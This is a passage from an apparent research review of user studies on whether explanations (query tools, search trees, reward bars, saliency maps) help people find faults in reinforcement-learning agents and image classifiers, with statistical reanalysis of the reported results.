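| Final answer was the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Score rose, stayed the same, fell | 4, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 3 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group made the better first suggestions. Both groups based them on the same two videos, so any effect of the tools must have come from the elimination task. Amitai and colleagues observed that people who had used HIGHLIGHTS suggested only the kinds of trigger they had seen there, while three of the ASQ-IT users suggested things that had never come up, such as the car's speed. The difference could also be due to chance, which would give the HIGHLIGHTS group at least this large a lead about one time in twelve.

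Querying helped users verify a suspected trigger. To establish that the trigger is being above a car in lane 2, rather than above a car in any lane, a reviewer needs to see the agent drive normally when it is above a car in other lanes. ASQ-IT users could ask for those clips, but HIGHLIGHTS users could not, and three of them gave up the correct trigger for a vaguer one. One explained that even a hundred more videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". Users also complained that HIGHLIGHTS tended to pick moments close to crashes and did not always include the event that had led to them. An importance score based on action values would likely do this, because the choice of action matters most just before a collision.

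The final answers alone are weak evidence that ASQ-IT is better. Four of its eight users gave exact answers, against one of five for HIGHLIGHTS, but if the tools were equally good, a result at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur about one time in three. The changes in score are stronger evidence. If the 13 people were shuffled between the groups at random, ASQ-IT would lead in average improvement by at least this much about 3 or 4 times in a hundred. But the HIGHLIGHTS group started with higher scores, so it had more room to fall, and two of its three falls were from 2 points, a score the final answer could not receive.

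### Querying depends on having a suspicion

With ASQ-IT, a computer does most of the sampling work, although the sampling problem remains. If a situation arises in 1 per cent of episodes, a library of 10,000 episodes should contain about a hundred examples, and a reviewer can retrieve a few of them in seconds. If the situation always triggers the fault, one clip could be enough to reveal it, whereas a reviewer watching random episodes would need 299 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

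But the reviewer first has to think of asking for that situation. The students had unusual help because they knew a trigger existed. In the elimination task they chose from a list, and in the later tasks they knew what the fault looked like and had two videos of it. Amitai and colleagues also don't report how often the trigger occurred in ordinary driving, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would find a rare trigger without such clues.

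A reviewer who doesn't suspect a particular fault could still search systematically, but could easily miss one triggered by several conditions at once. The motorway interface offers 25 combinations of starting lane and position, which someone could work through in an afternoon, but it allows 30,000 queries in all. The Frogger version allows almost 11 billion. In the verification task, the students made about six queries on average.

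The reviewer is also limited to the statements the expert defined. People in the first study wanted to specify the agent's speed and its distance from other cars, but the menus included neither, so nobody could have searched directly for a fault that depends on speed. An empty result is ambiguous, because the agent may avoid the situation or the library may not contain it. One student queried a difficult manoeuvre hoping to see the agent fail at it, and the researcher had to explain that the tool returns only clips in which the agent did what the query describes.

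Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using queries to look more closely. This fits their results, but they have not tested the combination, and it would work only if the summary contains some sign of the fault. With the CoinRun agent, a reviewer would probably have to think of moving the coin without any hint from the clips.

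## Whether labelling problems helps reviewers find more

A reviewer who describes a fault in general terms may recognise the next one more quickly. "A base gains health" is a more general description than "this number is wrong" because it could apply to any branch of a search tree rather than to a single box. In Khanna and colleagues' study, the 33 people in the AAR/AI group, who followed the structured review, could label each problem they reported in an optional free-text field. The 32 people in the comparison group had no such field.

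The researchers added the box to encourage people to search consistently, citing a review of security screening. They also wanted to know whether people would notice patterns that connected several faults. Two of the ten bugs, one at each decision, involved immortals that the enemy's buildings could not have produced. Someone who had labelled the first "impossible immortals" might have thought to check for the second.

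### What people wrote

Two researchers independently sorted the same fifth of the labels into eight categories, with 85 per cent agreement. One of them then sorted the rest.

| Category | Examples | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the game | "unit disappear", "suddenly immortals" | More than 120 |
| Concepts from AI or the explanation | "incorrect decision", "overestimation of ability" | More than 120 |
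| Names for groups of problems | "ai2", "problem2" | More than 80 |
| Not a problem after all | "no problem", "ignore this" | 70 |
| Place in the explanation | "second action", "outcome 2" | More than 30 |
| No attempt to categorise | "bored", "abc" | More than 30 |
| Counting or arithmetic | "nexus health calculation", "too many enemies" | Fewer than the names for groups |
| Out of time | "no time" | 6 |

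The group submitted about 435 reports. The counts in the table add up to more than that because one label could belong to several categories. For example, "Battlefield counting issues" fell under both game concepts and arithmetic.

The categories only partly show whether people saw patterns. Labels in the first two categories use the vocabulary of games or AI, but a label may still describe a single case, as "suddenly immortals" probably does. Using the same label for several similar faults would be better evidence that someone had seen a pattern. The names for groups come closest to this, but people who used them tended to score slightly lower than others. Some of those names, such as "problem2", may have been just numbering.

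### Suspicions that people dropped

Khanna and colleagues asked participants to report only problems, yet 70 of the labels were "not a problem after all". They mention that a few participants chose to report that parts of the tree were free of bugs. These labels are the closest the experiment comes to recording when people decided that the agent was right.

The paper doesn't report how many of those decisions were correct. At each marked place, people may have checked a suspicion and rightly dropped it, or they may have wrongly dismissed a real bug. Comparing the 70 places with the list of ten bugs would give a rough idea of how often each happened, although a place with none of those bugs could still contain another fault.

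These labels also affect the comparison between the groups, because a withdrawn suspicion lowers a person's precision just as a false alarm does. Without the 70 reports, the AAR/AI group's average would fall from 13.2 reports per person to 11.1, or from 2.1 to 1.8 times the comparison group's average. A larger share of the remaining reports would be correct, and the number of reports would explain less of the improvement in recall. This correction is rough, since people in the comparison group may also have withdrawn suspicions in their written descriptions.

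### Three ways of searching the tree

Khanna and colleagues use the labels, the reports and some of the click records to infer three ways people searched for problems. One was to go through the agent's reasoning step by step, much as a programmer reads through code. A participant who labelled a problem "bad decisions" checked the second level of the tree one box at a time, opening the branch below any box that looked doubtful before continuing along the same level.

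Another participant's report, labelled "Action-prediction incompatibility", seems to come from the same kind of search. The agent had added a baneling while expecting the enemy to save its money, but its estimated chance of winning stayed at 98 per cent. "I would think it would increase," the participant wrote. The objection is reasonable, although an estimate of 98 per cent has little room to rise, and it doesn't match any of the ten bugs.

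Other participants checked the numbers. Under the label "number", one reported that "the total marines are 9 but it only shows 6". Checking numbers takes more patience than insight, and someone could do it without judging whether the agent was playing well.

Participants also checked the predictions against the rules of the game. A participant who used the label "Nexus health" (a nexus is a base) noticed that an enemy base had low health in one state and full health in a later one, which the rules do not allow.

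Many searches probably mixed these methods. One of the more successful participants, who scored 12 points out of 20 against a group average of 4.7, noticed that a predicted state contained three more living marines than the one before, although nothing had changed to explain them. The label was "evaluated battlefield error", which the researchers counted as both a game concept and an AI concept. The participant proposed a corrected number but, when asked why the error had occurred, wrote, "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction."

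The paper doesn't report how many people searched in each way or how often each way led to a real bug. The rule that people finish one row at a time may have encouraged the step-by-step walk. Auditing and rule-checking suited this experiment particularly well, since most of the ten bugs were wrong counts or broken rules.

### What the correlations can show

Three kinds of label went with higher scores:

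| Kind of label | Correlation with total score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI concepts | 0.535 | 0.23 to 0.74 |
| Counting or arithmetic | 0.504 | 0.19 to 0.72 |
| Game concepts | 0.455 | 0.13 to 0.69 |

The other five kinds had small negative correlations. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so 0.535 corresponds to about 29 per cent. The intervals in the table come from a standard approximation, in which

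½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where r is the correlation and n is the number of people, here 33.

All three intervals lie above zero, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the intervals overlap almost completely, and the data can't show which kind of label is most strongly associated with success. The three results are also not independent, because about half of the game labels belonged to one or both of the other two categories.

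Some of the correlation may come from how the researchers calculated it. According to a caption in the paper, they compared "the scores in each categorization scheme" with each person's total score. If those scores are the points a person earned on reports with each kind of label, then the researchers compared parts of a total with that total, and a part usually correlates with its whole. When a total consists of k unrelated parts that vary equally, each part has a correlation of 1/√k with the total, which is 0.5 for four parts and 0.35 for eight. Correlations not far from those in the table could therefore appear even if labelling had no effect.

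If the researchers instead counted each person's labels, people who found more bugs could have more meaningful labels even if labelling did not help them find bugs. They submit more reports that deserve such a label. Someone who understands a fault can also name it, while someone who is merely puzzled may write "cant understand", as one participant did.

Everyone in the group had the box and chose how to use it, so people who wrote conceptual labels may also have differed from the others in ways that helped them find bugs. They may have known the genre better, worked more patiently or written more fluently. Fluent writing would raise the score directly, because half the points for each bug were for describing it. The researchers also read some of the reports to interpret unclear labels, so writing a clear report could have both raised a person's score and made the researchers more likely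 to classify that person's label as conceptual.

The scores in the paper's examples vary a lot. Two people who used the label "bad prediction" scored 7 and 5, one who wrote "winning percentage" scored 14, and one who wrote "number off" scored 3.

The negative correlations count slightly against the idea that labels help by making people search consistently. If that were the main benefit, numbering the problems or noting their location should have helped too. Perhaps only conceptual labels help, because reviewers can use them to decide what to look for next. But the same result would appear if labels did nothing and the people who understood the faults happened to label them with concepts. Khanna and colleagues present the benefit of labelling as a hypothesis, and their data don't support a stronger claim.

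### Evidence from research on learning

Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling may have led people to explain the faults to themselves. Psychologists call this self-explanation, which means trying to work out how new information fits together instead of only reading it. Early studies, such as one by Chi and colleagues in 1989, found that students who explained more to themselves also learned more. But able students may simply explain more, and the research on labels has the same difficulty.

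Later experiments dealt with this by prompting some learners to explain and comparing them with learners who got no prompts. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers from the Technical University of Munich, describes a meta-analysis of these experiments. Prompted learners did 0.55 standard deviations better on average, so about 70 per cent of them did better than the average learner in the comparison groups.

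The effect varied with the kind of prompt. Clearing House Unterricht lists effects of 0.87 for prompts to conceptualise (13 studies), 0.68 for prompts to explain (12 studies) and 0.42 for prompts to justify (20 studies). Metacognitive prompts, which ask learners to judge their own understanding, had an effect of 0.19 in three studies, too small to distinguish from zero. Naming the concept behind a fault seems closest to conceptualising. The kinds of prompt were tested in different studies, with different learners and materials, so the prompts may not explain all of the variation.

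This makes it plausible that labelling helps reviewers find more problems, but the size of any effect is hard to guess. AAR/AI's questions already prompt self-explanation, and a label of two or three words may add little. Labelling also takes time that reviewers might otherwise spend checking another branch. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson found in 2013 that children who explained their answers to mathematics problems did little better than children who spent the extra time on more problems.

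Students in these experiments are also usually trying to understand correct material, whereas a reviewer is looking for mistakes. Explaining a decision may make it seem sensible when it isn't. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, quote a participant as an example of self-explanation. The participant thought the agent was saving minerals, the money in the game, to eventually buy immortals and do great damage to an enemy base. The guess may have described the agent's play well, but the search tree contained no such plan. Labelling might carry less of this risk than a "why" question, because the reviewer has to name a mistake instead of making sense of a decision, but nobody has compared the two.

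### An experiment on labelling

*Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans*, by Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, describes how the team planned the original experiment for about 60 people, to compare reviews that used AAR/AI as a whole with reviews that did not. The team did not test the effect of labelling separately, and Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they also never measured the separate effect of asking people to predict the agent's next action.

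To isolate the effect of labelling, researchers could give everyone AAR/AI and the same amount of time, and randomly assign people to three versions of the software. The first would have no label box, the second would require a label naming the kind of mistake the agent had made, and the third would require only a number for each problem. If people who named the mistakes found more bugs than people who numbered them, the concepts in the labels would probably be responsible, since both groups had to keep a record.

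The people who score the reports should also not see the labels, so that the labels don't influence the scores. They should give separate scores for marking the right place and for describing the fault. Some trees should contain no known faults, so that the researchers can count false alarms and check whether people are right when they drop a suspicion.

Such an experiment would need more people than the first one. If labels improved recall by 0.55 standard deviations, the average effect of self-explanation prompts, each of the two groups would need about 53 people for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant difference. A smaller effect is more likely, because the labels would be added to AAR/AI's other questions. For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, each group would need about 175 people.

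The existing data could provide a weaker test sooner. Khanna and colleagues have the labels and click records of the participants who found the two impossible immortals at the first decision. They could check whether those who gave that fault a conceptual label were more likely to find the related fault at the second decision than those who didn't. More capable reviewers might still have both written better labels and found more faults, but the label would at least have come before the discovery it was supposed to help with.

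## What explanations cost the reviewer in effort and time

Reading an explanation takes time and attention that a reviewer could spend watching more games. A reviewer with hundreds of decisions to check may also give up on an explanation that is accurate but tiring. Several research groups have therefore asked people how demanding they found the work. Participants reported that explanations made it harder in one experiment and easier in another.

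### Useful and wasted effort

Psychologists who study learning call mental effort "cognitive load" and divide it into intrinsic, germane and extraneous load. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) applies these terms to people trying to understand an AI agent.

Intrinsic load is the effort the problem itself requires. For example, a reviewer has to do some counting to recognise the impossible immortals in a Tug of War search tree, however the tree is drawn.

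Germane load is the effort of learning and applying what an explanation contains. For example, a reviewer has to learn that the reward-decomposition bars for the enemy's two bases add up to the agent's chance of winning, but can then apply this to every branch.

Extraneous load is effort that doesn't help solve the problem, such as panning back across the tree to find an earlier state or working out which of a dozen boxes matters. The usual advice is to reduce it so that people have more attention for the problem itself. Minimizing total effort is not the goal, because a reviewer could do that by approving a tree after only a glance.

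Designers also have to balance completeness against simplicity. An explanation that omits part of the agent's reasoning may omit the fault, but Khanna and colleagues warn that a complete explanation can make the fault hard to find among the details.

### What the questionnaire measures

Most of these studies used the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill in after a task. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how successful they felt. With separate scales, researchers can tell, for example, that people felt rushed but not frustrated, which they couldn't tell from a single rating.

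The questionnaire measures how the work felt, which probably affects whether people keep using an explanation. But it does not separate the three kinds of load, so a high rating for mental demand could come from careful thought about a real fault or from a long search for the right chart.

The ratings also cover everything people did in the session, including learning the rules and answering the researchers' questions. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare groups that did the same tasks, one with the explanation and one without. But most people in these groups have tried only one version, so they can't say whether the other would have been harder.

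### Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University in 2018, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple game in which the agent controls a tank and repeatedly chooses which of four objects to attack. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends. Whenever it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ends when it dies. The agent had trained on 30,000 games and estimated six types of reward separately.

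Everyone watched the same 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward-decomposition bars for each possible attack, a third saw both, and the last saw no explanation. Each group had 30 to 32 people. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others.

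At the end, participants described how the agent worked and filled in the NASA-TLX. The researchers scored the descriptions on four points, worth 25 per cent each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They gave small bonuses for subtler observations and deducted marks for misconceptions. The experiment therefore measured how well people understood and predicted the agent rather than how well they found its faults.

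Only the group given both explanations scored significantly higher than the group given none. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations. If the explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 200 times.

One explanation alone may have given a smaller benefit, too small to detect in groups of this size, so this does not establish that people need both. When the researchers combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a benefit from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

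### Why reward bars felt harder

People who saw reward bars rated mental demand 0.54 standard deviations higher than people who saw only saliency maps. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Anderson and colleagues left the group with no explanation out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how demanding either explanation was compared with none.

Some of the additional effort may have been useful. The reasons that people gave for their predictions suggest that they used the reward bars much more than the saliency maps:

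| Explanation | Decisions, out of 14, at which people cited the current state of the game | Times people predicted the next explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | Not applicable |
| Saliency maps | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Reward bars | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Both | 10.4 | 3.3 |

People with reward bars often predicted the agent's move by imagining which attack would have the tallest bars. People with only saliency maps reasoned much like those with no explanation, and they may have found their task less demanding partly because they made little use of the maps. Anderson and colleagues caution that some may have used the maps without the researchers noticing, since a remark about an enemy's health could come from either the map or the game.

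The reward-bar group also referred to the game significantly less often than the other groups. Anderson and colleagues suggest that they may have spent too much of their limited time looking at the bars. This could be a serious problem for someone looking for faults, since a reviewer absorbed in a chart may overlook a bad decision in the game.

### Too much to read

The researchers describe the load of the combined explanation as disproportionately high, meaning higher than the two separate explanations would lead one to expect. They calculated the expected rating for time pressure as

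E = N + (S − N) + (R − N) = S + R − N

where N is the average rating with no explanation, S with saliency maps and R with reward bars. The people who saw both felt more time pressure than this predicts. They also took longer than the same calculation predicts for their actual time.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.015 for the difference in felt time pressure, but this appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. The test also appears to treat the expected rating as exact, although it was estimated from three other groups. If ratings varied equally in all the groups, allowing for this uncertainty would roughly halve the test statistic, and chance would produce a difference this large about one time in four.

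The combined display also contained more than the other two displays put together, because it showed four rows of saliency maps while the saliency group saw only one. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but without eye-tracking they could not tell how many rows people read. The extra load could therefore come from the number of maps rather than from combining maps with bars. Still, some people found the combined display too much, and one called it "confusing all around".

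At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, people with both explanations made the least accurate predictions of any group, and those with no explanation made the most accurate. At the sixth, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, and one person with no explanation predicted this for that reason. Another, who had seen both explanations, reasoned that the agent considers its own health first, then whether a target is a friend or an enemy, and that it attacks enemies with more health. The researchers counted the last rule as correct when they scored the descriptions, and it holds in general, but it gave the wrong answer here.

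Participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so their mistakes came from what they remembered or inferred from earlier decisions. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. If the four groups had been equally good at predicting, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that the group with both explanations came last and the group with none came first at three or more of the 14 decisions.

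The explanations did help at the three decisions that involved an enemy tank, where both groups with reward bars predicted better than the groups without them. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, which surprised most people. At four of the 14 decisions, including one of those three, at least three-quarters of the people with no explanation were already right, so explanations could not help much. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people should be able to call up explanations when they want them, instead of having to read everything every time. But a reviewer who feels sure of the agent's reasons may not open the explanation that would reveal an error.

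The agent also developed a fault during training that the researchers called paranoia. It sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, so it learned to expect penalties for hurting them. It kept expecting them after the random attacks had stopped, even when it was about to attack an enemy. The fault was visible in the reward bars, but only 8 of the 62 people who had seen the bars described it, and nobody in the other groups did. The researchers had asked how the agent worked, so others may have noticed the fault without mentioning it. Still, the most demanding explanations did not make it obvious.

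### A process that took longer but did not feel harder

Khanna and colleagues, from the same laboratory, expected AAR/AI to feel more demanding than an unstructured review. They used the NASA-TLX without its question on physical demand, because the sessions were online. None of the five remaining scales differed significantly between the groups (p-values from 0.133 to 0.878), but the participants using AAR/AI spent significantly longer on both decisions (p = 0.025 and p = 0.013).

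AAR/AI may have required extra effort that the questionnaire comparison was too small to detect. Eight people in the AAR/AI group and six in the other did not complete the questionnaire, which left 25 and 26 people to compare. If AAR/AI had increased mental demand by 0.54 standard deviations, the difference that Anderson and colleagues found for reward bars, a comparison of this size would have detected it slightly less than half the time. An effect would need to be almost 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

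Time pressure was the scale with the smallest p-value. The groups differed on it by about 0.43 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.13 to 0.98), so the data are compatible with either no difference or a large one.

The missing answers could also have affected the result, because people filled in the questionnaire at the end of a two-hour session and the most tired may have been the most likely to skip it. Both groups had the same long tutorial and the same search tree, and these could have largely determined how hard people found the session.

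AAR/AI may also have replaced the effort of deciding where to look next and when to stop, which reviewers without a set process face, with the effort of answering the same questions about every problem. The two could feel equally demanding, and the questionnaire would not distinguish between them. However demanding the work felt, the AAR/AI group spent more time on it, though they also found more of the faults.

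### How reviewers ration their attention

People who can choose what to read often ignore much of what is available, as Dodge and colleagues saw among the ten people in their ranking study. The software offered three displays of the agents' scores for the squares on the board. One arranged the scores by turn, another drew a small chart for each of the 36 squares, and the third sorted the scores from best to worst.

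The researchers call people's choices "explanation diets", a term from information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. Two of the ten people spent more than 90 per cent of their time on the display arranged by turn. After about five minutes, one of them noticed that the best agent was misjudging its chances and could have guaranteed a win earlier. This person kept to the same display for more than an hour and eventually ranked every agent correctly. The person said the display felt familiar because it resembled the charts of winning chances in sports coverage.

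Another participant decided during the tutorial that the display with 36 charts was too busy and refused to use it. Others liked it because its charts did not overlap, and one said it "just seemed cleaner". Most participants used more than one display. Five spent at least ten minutes on one before moving to another, and two switched rapidly back and forth to compare them. People disagreed about each display, so its average load rating could hide large differences between users.

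People also had to choose between studying explanations and watching more games. Those who watched many games usually ranked the agents more accurately, and when the researchers asked what in the explanation had helped, they often gave no answer or wrote "Nothing". One person who watched few games saw the best agent play only once, in a game it lost, and placed it third. This person had spent the time on explanations and saw too few games to judge how well the agent usually played.

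Keeping track of earlier games also took effort. One participant drew a small diagram of each agent's opponents and results, used the diagrams to decide which games to watch next, and ranked the agents perfectly. Another wrote down only the winners and then thought they had hardly watched the worst agent, although it had played in three of the seven games so far. Software could easily keep such a record, which would spare reviewers some unnecessary effort while leaving all the judgment to them.

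These observations come from ten people who chose their own methods. They show how differently people work, but not which method would be best for everyone.

### An explanation that reduced the load

Extra material does not always make a task feel harder. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked 70 people online to work out why a simulated robot had failed at a task. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. Thirty-seven of the participants also saw, with each snapshot, a generated picture of what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly.

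The researchers found, as they had expected, that these people reported a lower cognitive load than the 33 without the pictures. The pictures may have reduced the work because they bore directly on the question people had to answer. People who had them could compare two images instead of searching the video for whatever had gone wrong. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people had to answer a broader question, how the agent worked, and decide for themselves which bars and maps were relevant.

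The robot study was also shorter. Half its participants finished within about 21 minutes, whereas the tank sessions lasted about two hours. Its participants filled in the NASA-TLX once, after all four failures, and it includes a question about how successful they felt. Pictures that made people more confident of their answers could have improved that rating even if the task took just as much thought.

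### Explanations that suit some people better than others

The experiment by Anderson and colleagues gives some evidence that explanations can make up for a lack of experience. Among people with no explanation, those with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games tended to describe the agent better, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation was 0.31 for people with saliency maps, −0.02 for those with reward bars and −0.19 for those with both. Correlations with being an engineering student followed a similar but weaker pattern.

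Chance would produce a difference as large as the one between the correlations of 0.44 and −0.19 only once or twice in a hundred times. But this is the largest of several possible comparisons, and the correlations depend heavily on the 27 of 124 people who were not experienced players. Experience made little difference to how well people predicted the agent's moves, whichever explanation they saw.

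Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach*, studied five differences in how people approach unfamiliar software: their attitude to risk, their confidence with computers, their reasons for using technology, whether they learn by following steps or by trying things out, and whether they gather information comprehensively or select what looks useful. A display with many charts may take much more effort for people who gather information comprehensively, because they may feel obliged to read every chart.

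A team of AI practitioners built software that explained an agent playing a version of noughts and crosses. They then reviewed the software from the point of view of Abi, an invented user who avoids risk, lacks confidence with computers and prefers to follow steps. At each step, they asked whether Abi would know what to do and whether she would realise that she had done it correctly. This combination of traits is statistically more common among women, but the method looks for obstacles facing anyone who works this way, whatever their gender.

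Hamid and colleagues then gave the original software to 34 people and the revised version to 35, none of whom had taken an AI course. Those with the revised version engaged more with the explanations and understood the agent significantly better. The changes also made the software work better for women and narrowed the gap between women and men. Some people's difficulty with the explanations therefore came partly from the design of the software.

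The revised version did not help people predict the agent's moves, which surprised the researchers. They had also asked participants after each move whether they saw a flaw in the agent's reasoning, but used the answers to study understanding. After the sessions, they discovered that the amount of noise in the agent had varied from game to game. The agent's creator thought this had little effect on its play, but the researchers discarded participants' final descriptions of the agent because each person might have been describing several agents instead of one.

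## When an explanation hides a fault or points to the wrong one

Even an explanation that is easy to read may not show the fault. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the agent's decision. A search tree and the separate values behind reward-decomposition bars are part of the computation the agent used to choose its move. Saliency maps, generated counterfactual states and most written explanations come from other software that examines the agent afterwards. That software can misrepresent the agent, whereas the usual problem with a tree or a set of bars is that it leaves something out.

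### What a search tree leaves out

Lam and colleagues call their agent's tree "a sound certificate of the decision", so a reviewer who finds an impossible prediction in it has found a real fault. But the tree starts from only the 20 purchases that the ranking function kept, out of what can be tens of thousands. If the function wrongly discards the best purchase, the tree has no branch for it, and every remaining branch may be correct. If the function drops the opponent's most dangerous reply, the agent will be too confident, but the reviewer will see only weaker replies. The bugs that Khanna and colleagues used were all false predictions or estimates, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a missing branch.

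The tree also uses the agent's simplified description of the game, which divides each lane into four squares and leaves out the health of individual soldiers. If the agent misjudges a battle because half its soldiers are nearly dead, the tree won't show why. The tree displays the estimate at the end of each branch, but the network that produced it is unreadable.

Lam and colleagues could draw the tree because their agent plans with quantities people understand, such as the health of a base. They warn that agents that plan with learned internal codes will be harder to inspect. Someone would have to translate the codes into pictures or words, and the translation could be inaccurate.

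Reward bars can also hide errors. If the agent overestimates one source of reward and underestimates another of the same type, the errors cancel out and the bar looks normal.

### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

The blurring that Greydanus and colleagues used to make saliency maps produces images that never occur in the game, so the network's reaction to them may tell us little about how the agent plays. People can also misinterpret the maps. Of the 46 claims examined in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 had further experimental evidence.

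Atrey and colleagues tested three interpretations of this kind using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score directly, instead of blurring the picture.

In Breakout, a player can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. In one test, researchers shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel was highlighted less on the left and more on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended heavily on location. The test did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels.

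The second game was Amidar, a maze game in which the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results suffered to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, which is a strange thing for it to rely on, but a reviewer could not have used them to tell when the agent's play was about to break down.

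In the maps, enemies in Amidar also seemed to stand out more when they were close to the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and highlighting, although the paper's text reports no correlation for any of them. (The paper gives −0.298 for another enemy, but the accompanying p-value suggests a misprint for −0.030.) When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlation of −0.275 shrank to −0.028. Someone who had only watched the maps could easily have concluded that the agent was watching for nearby enemies when it wasn't.

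These tests covered one agent in each game, so they can't show how often such interpretations are wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, then changing the game to test those explanations.

### Known defects in image classifiers

Researchers have tested explanations against a wider range of known defects in image classifiers. Unlike an RL agent, an image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, then labels new ones without taking any actions.

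In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to recognise the backgrounds. When shown only a background, it gave the matching label 97 per cent of the time, and the saliency maps correctly marked the background as important.

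The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with each network's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings with three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps for the network that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Testers rejected networks with other defects more firmly, mainly because the labels were wrong. Everyone saw maps, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

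Some kinds of saliency map could not have revealed the defect to anyone. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, several methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those methods can't show damage to those layers.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested reviewers who did not know what defect to look for. They gave some networks a shortcut, such as a corner tag that always appeared with one label. Two hundred people rated sound and shortcut networks on the same scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers warned only some of the raters about possible shortcuts. Besides saliency maps, the study included concept scores, which measure how much a feature named in advance affects the label, and lists of the training pictures that had most influenced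 the network.

| Median rating | Sound, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Sound, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned, because those people never clearly rejected the shortcut networks. But those who saw saliency maps or concept scores did give the shortcut network a median rating one point below the sound one, while those who saw no explanations rated the two equally. The lower rating was still in the middle of the scale, which would not have stopped anyone from selling the network.

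The maps also produced false alarms. When a picture contained a tag, the maps tended to mark it even for networks that did not rely on tags. The maps gave little sign that a shortcut network relied on tags unless the picture contained one. To find the defect, a reviewer had to look at a picture with a tag, much as a reviewer of an RL agent has to see the situation that triggers a fault.

Other researchers disagree about how general this result is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. In RL, Rachum and colleagues have adapted the 2020 tests for their planned benchmark. The results for people may not transfer directly to RL, because the testers relied heavily on wrong labels. Someone reviewing an RL agent has no such labels to check and may have to depend more on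 the explanation.

### Mistaking an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people work out what an RL agent is trying to achieve. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents to do different things: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or die. The agent trained to survive gained half a point for each moment alive, and the agent trained to die lost half a point. A programmer could produce the agent that tries to die by mistakenly adding a minus sign, so the experiment is relevant to badly designed rewards.

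One hundred people recruited online saw game frames with explanations and chose each agent's goal from the list of four. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident", out of 400 | Correct among those | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
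|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
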